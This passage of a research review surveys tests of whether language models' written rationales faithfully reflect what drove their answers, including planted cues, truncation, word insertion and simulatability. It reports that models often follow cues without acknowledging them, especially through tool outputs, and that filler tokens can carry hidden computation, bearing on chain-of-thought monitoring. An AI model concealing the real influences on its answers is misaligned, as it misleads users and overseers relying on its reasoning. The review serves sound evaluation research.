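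Some of the failures may be noise, because Young asked each question only once without a cue. An answer that would have changed anyway therefore counts as influenced by the cue, even though there was no influence for the rationale to mention. The weakest of Young's six cues, which only moved the target answer to position (A), changed 186 answers. If chance produced about that many changes for every cue, it would account for over a quarter of the 650 changes for the earlier-conversation cue but under 6% of the 3,232 for the unauthorised answer. The earlier-conversation cue's low score of 35.5% may therefore exaggerate how often models conceal it. Asking each question twice without a cue would measure how often answers change by chance.

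These figures describe the reasoning, which users may not see. A simple keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young asked the model only to select an answer, so short replies may explain part of the gap.

Cues in a real system can also arrive less conspicuously than a sentence in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, before asking for an opinion. The evidence was either a summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. They separated how often the answer followed the preference from how often the reasoning recorded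 a decision to follow it:

silent following = share that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those record the decision, 20% of all answers follow the cue without recording it. Every model recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the preference. These rates are for opinion questions and may not apply to factual ones. But a question-answering system that retrieves documents receives much of its input through tools, so a test that plants cues only in the question could overestimate how much the system's rationales disclose.

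### Whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the planted-cue test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A rationale of a few sentences must leave out most of what happens inside a network, so it could accurately describe part of the process without mentioning the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three question-answering datasets. When a model switched its answer to the option suggested by a planted cue, its rationale omitted the cue at least 80% of the time. They then replaced the rationales that omitted the cue with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the changed answers had depended on rationales that failed the planted-cue test.

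Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many rationales for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentioned the cue. For the professor cue and one model, Gemma-3-4B, this chance approached 0.9 at k = 16. They take the increase as a sign of incompleteness, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If each rationale had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A user normally reads only one rationale, which would omit the cue 87% of the time. For two less obvious cues, more samples made little difference in the small models.

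Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the cued answer given question x and rationale c. Write x′ for the question with the cue and c′ for the rationale that the model writes after reading x′. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

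Suppose, with invented numbers, that *indigestion* has a probability of 0.08 with the original question and rationale. Adding the professor to the question but keeping the old rationale raises it to 0.20, a direct effect of 0.12. Using the original question with the new rationale, which is about greasy food, raises it to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.37. Most of the professor's influence then comes through the new rationale, even though it never mentions the professor. For the professor cue, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets.

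So these rationales helped produce the answers, but the one about greasy food would still mislead a reader about why the model chose *indigestion*. The reader would not expect the model to return to *have fun* once the mention of the professor was removed. The planted-cue test detects this problem, whatever it is called.

A rationale can also mention a cue that the model did not use. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines attempts to increase acknowledgement of cues by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state. Such a vector may simply draw the model's attention to the cue, which could make it rely on a wrong hint more often. Anyone who tries to increase acknowledgement should therefore also report how often the model uses the cue.

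### Cutting off or corrupting the reasoning

When the reasoning comes before the answer, an experimenter can edit it directly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked for the answer, and compared it with the answer the model gave after the full reasoning. In the added-mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued the reasoning from there.

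In one test question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The task is to find the percentage of the population that own at least four. The original reasoning gives 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2%, which is one of the choices. When the 24% in the reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, the nearest option below it. The model passed because its answer followed the altered reasoning. It would have failed if it had still chosen 7.2%, because its answer would not have depended on the written reasoning.

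For each test, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the share of the reasoning left intact. The score is the area above the curve, so 0 means the edits never changed the answer. The table shows scores for six of the eight tasks.

| Task | Truncation score | Added-mistake score | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
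| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Easy (elementary science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Removing all the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on the science questions. On LogiQA, the model depended on its reasoning without gaining much accuracy from it, which is another reason to measure dependence and accuracy separately.

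A failure shows that the answer did not need the text, but as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, a rationale written after the model has effectively settled on an answer can still describe the real reasons. On ARC Easy, the model scored 96% without any reasoning, so truncation was unlikely to change many answers. A pass is also inconclusive. If the last sentence of a rationale names *have fun*, the model may copy that answer without using the argument before it.

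Two further edits test for reasoning hidden from the reader. Paraphrasing the rationale would lower accuracy if the model had encoded information in its choice of words, and meaningless dots would raise accuracy if the model were calculating without writing out its steps. Lanham and colleagues found neither effect, but Gekhman and colleagues later found that filler improved factual recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A newer model may therefore do useful computation that its rationale does not record.

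Some tests check whether a particular rationale mattered, which averages over a dataset cannot show. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts truncation to single questions. It finds the point after which replacing the remaining steps with filler no longer changes the answer, and counts everything after that point as unfaithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a more specific edit, in which a model changes the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a chosen alternative answer. If "a good time" is changed to "a stomach ache", for example, the answer should change to *indigestion*. Random damage to the text could also change the answer, but it would rarely produce the intended one.

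### Inserting words into the question

The planted-cue test uses hints that an experimenter wrote in advance. Atanasova and colleagues search for ordinary words instead. A model called the editor inserts one or a few words into the input, trying four positions with four candidates at each, until the prediction changes. If W is the set of inserted words and e′ is the rationale for the new prediction, the rule is

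if W ∩ e′ = ∅, the rationale is unfaithful.

A rationale should pass if it paraphrases the inserted words, though the automatic version of the test checks only for the words themselves. Suppose inserting "sick" before "friends" changes the answer from *have fun* to *indigestion*. The rationale "sick people often have stomach trouble" would pass, and "hamburgers are greasy" would fail. In a real example from e-SNLI, adding "blue" to "a tall person in a suit" changed the label from neutral to contradiction, because the man in the premise wore black. The model's rationale, "A man is not a tall person," fails because it does not mention the color.

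They tested four designs built from T5-Base on three-choice CoS-E, combining the editor's insertions with random adjectives and adverbs:

| Design | Insertion changed the answer (%) | Rationale omitted the insertion, when the answer changed (%) | Both, as a share of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, rationale written without using the answer | 59.9 | 85.3 | 51.1 |
| One model, rationale written for the chosen answer | 56.8 | 85.6 | 48.6 |
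| Two models, rationale first, as in CAGE | 67.4 | 87.5 | 59.0 |
| Two models, one rationale for each possible answer | 63.6 | 81.8 | 52.0 |

Writing the rationale first did not make it more faithful on this measure, contrary to the argument for that order. Atanasova and colleagues found no ranking of the four designs that held across all their tests and datasets.

The figures in the last column would rise if the program tried more words, so 59% is not an estimate of how many rationales are unfaithful in normal use. The middle column depends less on the search, but the choice of words still affects it. Random insertions tended to go unmentioned more often than the editor's, possibly because the random ones were rarer in the data. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) has GPT choose the adjectives and adverbs to keep the sentences coherent.

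An inserted word can also change an answer indirectly, by shifting the model's reliance to another part of the question. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not test it. A rationale that repeats the whole question will always contain the inserted word, so it passes the test whether or not it is faithful. A low failure rate is therefore better evidence of faithfulness when the rationales are short.

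### Predicting the model's answers

If a rationale reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do. Hase and colleagues built an early version of this test, called leakage-adjusted simulatability, in which the observer predicts the model's answer to the same question. Label leakage makes this trivial, so they divide the rationales into a leaking and a non-leaking group. Within each group they calculate

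G = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question only,

and the score is the plain average, ½(G_leaking + G_non-leaking).

For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 rationales leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 200 lower it from 60% to 57%. The average gain is 19 points, but the adjusted score is ½(25 − 3) = 11. By this measure, rationales from the design that writes one for each possible answer scored close to the human rationales.

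Newer work mostly uses counterfactual simulatability, in which a predictor guesses the model's answer to a related input. The predictor already has the original answer, so an explanation gains nothing by restating it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10/0.30 = 0.33, meaning that they removed a third of the errors. A value of 0 means no help, and a negative value means that the explanations made predictions worse.

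Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions written from data tables, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. The related input was a real case from the same table that differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd wording that insertions can create. The study used 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, with five language models as predictors.

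Explanations helped for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5%, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. It varied even more by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Random variation in the models' answers limits the maximum score, but the limit for Qwen3-32B, estimated from repeated runs, was 77.8%, well above the 35.6% it reached.

A gain does not prove that the explanation came from the model's own decision process, because any sensible account of heart disease might help someone guess how a sensible model will answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table covers the top three models in each family.

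| Family | NSG with own explanation (%) | NSG with another model's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

(Differences come from unrounded figures.)

The models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, and the 95% intervals exclude zero. This is some of the best evidence that self-explanations contain information about the model itself. But the other models' explanations produced 88 to 95% of that gain, so most of what NSG measures in this setting is the value of a reasonable explanation from any source. The difference in the last column is a better indicator of faithfulness than the headline score.

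Some explanations were badly misleading. For 5.8 to 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the related case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. There can be an average gain even with many such cases, so it gives little assurance about any single explanation.

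An appendix extends the method to a question-answering dataset about social bias, but the main results are not about question answering in the usual sense. Hong and Roth apply the same kind of test to rationales and saliency together.

A model can also explain its answer by generating an edited input that would change it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) prompted ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to classify a text, edit it slightly to reverse their own prediction, and then classify the edited text. The explanation passes if the prediction changes. On film reviews and e-SNLI, the pass rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Prompting the model to identify the key evidence before editing made the edits resemble human highlights more closely but change the prediction less often.

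This pass rate partly reflects writing ability. Any competent writer can turn a positive film review into a negative one, and nearly every classifier will then change its label. Kalyvas and colleagues did not compare the edits with ones from another model, as Mayne and colleagues did, so the result does not show that larger models have more knowledge of their own decisions. Other tests give a different picture of size:

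| Study | What it measured | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Whether reasoning changes the answer | Lower at 175 billion parameters than at 13 billion on seven of eight tasks |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Several tests | No trend from 7 to 40 billion |
| Young | Acknowledgement of a planted cue | No clear trend |
| Mayne and colleagues | NSG | Higher within two open families, no trend among commercial models |
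| Kalyvas and colleagues | Whether the model's own edit changes its prediction | Higher |

These results are compatible. A stronger model answers more questions without needing its written reasoning, which lowers its truncation score, and also writes more effective edits. The evidence as a whole therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that larger models are more faithful.

### Whether any of these tests measures faithfulness

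Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other. A model could use one internal process to answer and another to explain, and still produce outputs that agree. They therefore consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

Eight existing tests of faithfulness gave widely varying results on 11 open models. For LLaMA-2-7B on e-SNLI, 1% of rationales passed the planted-cue test, 58% passed the added-mistake test and 65% passed the insertion test (which used explanations written after the answer). GPT-2 scored 100% on the planted-cue test and 0% on the added-mistake test because neither cues nor mistakes affected its answers. Young's version of the planted-cue test avoids this artefact by counting only answers that the cue changed.

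Their alternative, CC-SHAP, compares how the input contributes to the answer and to the rationale. It computes a Shapley value φⱼ for each input token, then divides by the total so that the two sets of scores are comparable:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

For the rationale, it averages these ratios over all the generated tokens. With a for the answer's ratios and e for the rationale's, the score is their cosine similarity:

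CC-SHAP = Σⱼ aⱼeⱼ / (‖a‖ ‖e‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the answer and the rationale draw on the input in the same proportions, and it can fall to −1. For example, in the earlier model that picks *have fun* from grammar alone, "trying", "friends" and "hamburger" might contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the answer, but 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the rationale about a good time. The similarity is then 0.17/(0.81 × 0.65), or about 0.32, which correctly indicates that the two rely mainly on different words.

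Average CC-SHAP scores for the models were low, ranging from −0.21 to 0.35 on the three tasks in the paper's main results. It is unclear how much of this is due to unfaithfulness, because writing a sentence involves grammar and word choice, which may draw on the question differently from choosing an answer, even when the stated reason is right. Nobody has established what a faithful rationale should score. CC-SHAP also relies on approximate Shapley values, and the saliency tests above give little reason to trust such values on general-purpose models without checking. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank present it as a finer measure of self-consistency and a step towards measuring faithfulness.

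In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) raise other objections to the existing tests. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance. They react to trivial edits such as a missing comma, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model. They also answer from memory when someone removes the relevant words, and asking for an explanation can change the prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. They want researchers to also judge explanations by whether people can act on them.

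Most of these are reasons to add controls. Repeated runs measure chance variation, as Mayne and colleagues showed with their ceiling for Qwen3-32B, and using real related cases avoids artificial edits. The claim about access is harder to reconcile with the advantage that self-explanations have over explanations from other models. That advantage is small, but it also appears in Gemma 3 models, which produce no separate reasoning text to draw on. Shifting the focus to usefulness doesn't remove the need for faithfulness tests either, since Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

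The self-consistency objection is stronger against passed tests than failed ones. If a professor's opinion changes an answer and the rationale mentions only greasy food, the rationale has left out a cause, whatever we later discover about the network's internals. A pass, however, can always have an explanation other than faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues accept this limit and treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness.

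Mayne and colleagues worry that planted cues will stop being informative once models no longer fall for them. The open models in Young's study still did, and cues changed an average of 20 to 45% of their answers, depending on the model.

In a few experiments, researchers now look inside the network. Zaman and Srivastava used a method that trains a model to forget one reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes when it responds without writing any reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable rationales contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten, even though all of them had omitted a planted cue. The share was lower for Gemma-3-4B. A rationale passes if it has one such step, so a pass shows only that part of the rationale matches what the model uses.

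*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to locate what drives the answer. Across 30 reasoning texts, the correlation between acknowledging a cue and the measured effect of the patch was 0.006. In the nine cases where the cue had changed the answer, the correlation was 0.58, but nine cases are too few to rule out no relationship.

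## Rationales and saliency tested on the same questions

The tests described so far measured rationales and saliency maps separately, on different models and with different scores. Few researchers have run both on the same inputs. Of the studies below, only Hong and Roth's compares free-text rationales with saliency in question answering. The others use classification tasks, and their self-explanations are lists of words, so they cannot show whether a written sentence explains an answer better than a map does. They do show how easily the design of a comparison can determine which method scores better.

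### Free-text rationales against highlighted sentences

Hong and Roth used SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage doesn't answer. They paired each of 1,204 questions with another about the same passage. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both, replying "NA" when they found no answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question. The score is how much the percentage of exact matches rose when GPT-5-mini also had an explanation of the model's first answer.

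The saliency explanations came from MExGen. The table shows the gain in points for each explanation, with an example of each for a question about who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805.

| Explanation | For the engine question | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Arthur Woolf patented the engine in 1805, not 1804 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | The full sentence, which also mentions a method from 1804 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
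| That sentence and its highest-scoring word | The full sentence, then "Arthur" | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc rationale | The text links Woolf directly to the 1805 patent | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | The model appears to rely on Woolf's 1805 patent | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring word | "Arthur" | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Most of these gaps are too large to be due to chance. Llama's reasoning corrected 332 wrong predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong, a gain of 24.0 points (95% interval about 21 to 27). Its post-hoc rationales corrected 90 and made 51 wrong, a gain with a 95% interval of about 1 to 5 points.

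Whether rationales or saliency did better depended on the type of each. Chain of thought did better than the highest-scoring sentence, which did better than a post-hoc rationale, which did slightly better than a single word. Single words did worst because they leave out information that a follow-up question may need. For example, if the follow-up question asked when Woolf devised the method, the predictor could find the date in the full sentence but would learn almost nothing from "Arthur".

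Presentation mattered about as much as the source of the explanation. For Llama, the same saliency scores produced a gain of 16.9 points when presented as a quoted sentence, 8.9 points when one word was added to the sentence and 1.7 points when it was reworded. Rewording drops some details, but adding a word does not, so the predictor must have responded to the emphasis as well as the facts. A different template could change the gap between saliency and rationales by several points.

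Hong and Roth also tested whether any sentence from the passage would have helped as much. With Llama, random sentences raised exact matches by an average of 4.5 points over three draws, compared with 16.9 for the sentence MExGen chose. The choice of sentence therefore accounts for about 12 points. A stricter control would quote the sentence that contains the model's answer, which anyone can find without computing saliency. MExGen picked that sentence in both of the paper's worked examples.

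For chain of thought, the matching control is reasoning borrowed from another model:

| Model whose answers GPT-5-mini predicted | Gain from its own reasoning | Gain from the other two models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 19.0 and 22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 16.3 and 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 20.1 and 21.8 |

Reasoning borrowed from another model gave 79 to 98% of the gain, similar to the borrowed explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues. Most of the predictor's gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, and at most 5 points were specific to the model. Hong and Roth did not swap saliency between models in the same way, so their results do not show whether reasoning or saliency carries more information about the model itself.

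The advantage of sentence saliency over post-hoc rationales also shrank with a different predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's behavior, chain of thought still gained 17.9 points, but the highest-scoring sentence gained only 3.9 and post-hoc rationales 1.6. The two predictors often disagreed about whether Llama would answer, and agreed for only 40% of the questions when given the highest-scoring sentence.

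### Whether the explanations gave away the follow-up answer

The large gain from chain of thought means much less if the reasoning contains the answer to the follow-up question. Hong and Roth write that they generated explanations for the model's original answer, and the predictor's prompt describes them that way. However, in both of their case studies, the reasoning covers the subject of the follow-up. One follow-up asks for the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine. According to the reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the predictor changes its guess from a date to "NA", which is what the model answered. The other asks who supposedly killed Tugh Temür. The reasoning names El Temür as a suspected poisoner, and that was the model's answer, but here the predictor switched away from it.

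Overlap between the questions could explain both cases. The people who wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 imitated answerable ones, so two questions about a passage may differ by a single name. The second reasoning text describes the poisoning of someone called Kusala and would fit an original question about his death. The paper gives neither original question, and its appendices do not show which question the reasoning answered.

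The size of the gain adds to the doubt. Llama's post-hoc rationales average 26 words and its reasoning averages 31, and for the engine question the two contain nearly the same information. If both explain the same answer, it is hard to see why the reasoning helps the predictor seven times as much. A leak would also explain why reasoning transfers so well between models, since a text that contains the right answer to the follow-up will help predict the answer of any model that usually gets it right.

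A separate problem affecting all the explanations is that the predictor may not have seen the passage. The paper's formulas include the passage in the predictor's input, but the printed prompts contain only the two questions, the first answer and any explanation. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed that the Office of Eastern Medicine dated from 1890, although the passage gives 1263 for the Western one and no date for the Eastern one. It seems to have guessed without the passage. If so, an explanation that quotes the passage helps partly by supplying missing text, and might help a reader who has the passage much less. This would fit the finding that quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

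Hong and Roth argue that a second experiment makes leakage a less likely explanation. They trained a small Qwen model, the student, to imitate each larger model's answers, and trained another version to reproduce the explanations as well. They then gave both versions the passage and the follow-up question, with no explanation. Learning Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 15.3 points, while learning the highest-scoring sentences changed them by 1 point or less for every model. But learning Mistral's reasoning added only 3.3 points, fewer than the 4.3 from its post-hoc rationales. The follow-up questions also appear to come from the same pairs as the training questions, so any answers in the reasoning could have reached the student through training.

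Hase and colleagues' leakage adjustment would help here, with leakage defined as reasoning that contains the answer to the follow-up question. Until someone applies it, the 18 to 24 points for chain of thought probably overstate how much a model's reasoning about one question reveals about its answer to another.

### Outputs that hardly respond to missing words

In the classification studies, a model lists or scores the important words in its input, so the same word-removal tests can be applied to self-explanations and saliency maps. These tests are informative only if removing words changes the model's output, and in two of the studies the output often stayed the same.

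In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues had ChatGPT classify 100 film reviews as positive or negative. Under one prompt, it scored every word before classifying the review, and under the other, it classified the review first. The researchers had no access to the model's probabilities, so they used the confidence figure ChatGPT wrote next to its answer. They computed occlusion and LIME under the same two prompts.

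| Order | Scores from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Answers that flip without the top word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, then answer | ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16 |
| | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13 |
| | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18 |
| Answer, then scores | ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7 |
| | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10 |
| | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14 |

No method performs best throughout. Huang and colleagues conclude that the self-explanations perform on a par with the others, but they suspect that the tests could not separate good explanations from bad ones. ChatGPT gives round confidence figures and changes them little. It reported a confidence of 0.90 for one review that praised "the greatest" of family fantasy films. After the researchers removed "greatest" and most of the other content, leaving only "One of the, movies", it still reported 0.80.

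Deleting a single word left ChatGPT's confidence exactly the same for 82.6% of words when it scored the words first, and for 54.5% when it answered first. Occlusion gives all of those words a score of zero, so their order in the removal test is random. The three methods also differed considerably in which words they scored as important, even though their test results were similar. The table has no row for random scores, so it cannot show whether all three were good or all three were poor.

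The self-explanations took far less time and computation. LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies of each review and took about 20 minutes per explanation, whereas ChatGPT produced its scores along with its answer. But asking for them may have lowered accuracy. ChatGPT classified 92% of the reviews correctly when it gave no explanation, 88% when it answered and then scored the words, and 85% when it scored them first. When it listed only a few top words, the figures were 83% and 80%. With 100 reviews, the drop from 92% to 88% is only four reviews and could easily be chance, though all four explanation prompts did worse. LIME and occlusion don't change the original answer, so a comparison should count any loss of accuracy against the self-explanation.

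In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared models' word-list explanations of their own answers with attention and gradient scores on e-SNLI. They measured how often the predicted label changed when the chosen words were masked (the flip rate). Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing among the three labels. They gave almost every pair of sentences the same label, which the researchers call collapsed predictions.

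With such a model, every explanation fails the test. Masking all the words in both sentences flipped only 2.3% of Mistral's answers and 0.3% of Llama-2's. When Fayyaz and colleagues also masked the instructions, the flip rate rose to as much as 100%, so the models were relying on the instructions and hardly at all on the sentences. A flip rate of 2% therefore doesn't show that a word list is unfaithful, because even a perfect explanation of the sentences could hardly have scored higher. The problem depends on the model, since masking everything flipped 70% of the answers from Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning.

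### The number and order of the masked words

Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the three open models on 5,000 e-SNLI examples and repeated the test. The table gives results from the first version of their paper, on 300 test pairs. For each pair, they masked at most as many words as the human highlight contained.

| Masked words | Mistral-7B, flip rate (%) | Llama-2-7B, flip rate (%) | Llama-3-8B, flip rate (%) |
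|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient scores | 52.7 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| Highest attention weights | 48.0 | 61.0 | 48.7 |
| Words the model named (two prompts) | 37.0, 40.3 | 50.3, 55.0 | 47.0, 50.7 |
| Human highlight | 49.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Random words | 32.7 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| Every word | 66.3 | 63.0 | 77.3 |

Masking random words often changed the label, because masking any words damages the sentence and can change how it is labeled. Masking words chosen by gradient scores changed Mistral's label 20 points more often than masking random words did, compared with 4 to 8 points for the words that Mistral named. Gradient scores had a smaller lead for the two Llama models, and on Llama-2 the words named in response to one of the prompts did slightly better. Results were mixed on a second task, in which the models identified people's medical occupations from short biographies.

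The second version of the paper reports a much wider gap for Mistral on e-SNLI. Masking the words that Mistral named flipped 16% of its answers, compared with 50% for gradient saliency and 27% for random words. The researchers had reworded the prompts and increased the number of passes through the training data from five to ten.

A flip rate below the random baseline is odd, because even a careless list should do about as well as chance. One possible cause is that the lists were too short. Fayyaz and colleagues note that models often name the wrong number of words, or words that do not occur in the input. Limiting the number of masked words trims long lists but doesn't add words to short ones. The number clearly matters, since in the first version Mistral's lists flipped 53 and 64% of answers when the researchers set no limit, at least as many as gradient scores flipped with a limit.

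The wording of the prompt may matter too. The prompt contains a label and an instruction to name the words most relevant to understanding the relationship between the two sentences. This instruction is about the text, so a model could follow it well while naming words that had little effect on its own classification. For the hamburger question, someone could reasonably name "hamburger" and "friends" as important even if the model had chosen *have fun* from grammar alone.

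Brandl and Eberle (2026) found the opposite in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They tested four open models on film reviews and on news articles that might describe signs of forced labour. They gradually masked words and measured how far the correct answer's lead over the alternative fell. Over the first 5 to 10% of masked tokens, masking the words the models had named reduced this lead more steeply than masking the top tokens from two attribution methods. These were gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs layer by layer.

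Much of this lead may come from how Brandl and Eberle ordered the words. A model's list has no ranking, so they tried the listed words and masked first whichever one most reduced the correct answer's margin. In effect, they sorted the self-explanation by the test's own measure, while the attribution methods were tested with their own rankings.

The earlier occlusion scores for the hamburger question show how much sorting words by their measured effect can help. Suppose a model lists "eating", "friends" and "with". Masking each word alone lowers the probability of *have fun* by 0.12, 0.41 and 0.08 respectively. Masking the same three words in random order gives an average first drop of about 0.20. Sorting them by measured effect puts "friends" first, which raises the first drop to 0.41. When Brandl and Eberle masked the listed words in random order, the steep early fall disappeared.

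The attribution methods were also at a disadvantage because they scored the whole prompt. Their highest scores often went to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text, and in the news articles they also picked out publishers' names such as Reuters and CNN. These scores aren't necessarily wrong, because a network may need the opening marker to process the text at all. But formatting tokens near the top of the ranking leave fewer places there for words from the article. Fayyaz and colleagues didn't have this problem because they masked only words in the two sentences. Both the ordering and the formatting tokens favoured self-explanations in the study by Brandl and Eberle, so the two studies may disagree less about the explanations than their conclusions suggest.

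The news articles also revealed a weakness in gradual masking. The correct answer's lead sometimes fell sharply and then partly recovered as more words were masked. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of the evidence around it. Masking slightly more words before scoring could therefore change which of two explanations ranks higher.

### Agreement with people

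The two versions of the paper by Fayyaz and colleagues also differ on whether the models' own word lists or attribution better match the words people highlighted. In the first version, the models' lists generally scored higher on F1, which combines the share of chosen words that people also chose with the share of human-chosen words that the method found. With the number of words matched, the best list for each open model scored 48 to 59 on the biographies, compared with 39 to 41 for the best attribution method. On e-SNLI, the two scored almost the same. In the second version, attribution scored higher in most comparisons.

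Fine-tuning may be part of the reason. In the first version, it raised the agreement of Llama-2's gradient-based scores on e-SNLI by 8 to 9 points but barely changed the agreement of its word lists. The longer training in the second version could have widened attribution's lead, although the new prompts could also have changed the lists. Citations of this paper for the claim that self-explanations look more human should specify the version.

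Agreement also depends heavily on the task. Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their models' lists mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.6 against human highlights on English film reviews, but only 0.12 to 0.24 on claims about climate change. Those claims are hard for people too, and the three annotators averaged 0.36 with one another.

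These figures measure plausibility and, as with LIME on CoS-E, they did not match the results of the removal tests. In the first version of the paper by Fayyaz and colleagues, before fine-tuning, the models' lists were at least as close to human highlights as attribution was. After fine-tuning, masking the listed words usually flipped fewer answers than masking the words chosen by attribution. For all three models, masking the words that people had highlighted on e-SNLI, without having seen the model's answers, flipped more answers than masking the same number of words that the model had named.

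### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | Self-explanation | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth | Question answering | Free text | Gain in predicting follow-up answers | Chain of thought, then sentence saliency, then post-hoc rationales |
| Huang and colleagues | Classification | Word scores and short word lists | Removal tests on stated confidence | Neither |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | Classification | Word list | Flip rate after fine-tuning | Usually saliency |
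| Brandl and Eberle | Classification | Word list | Fall in the correct answer's lead | Self-explanation |

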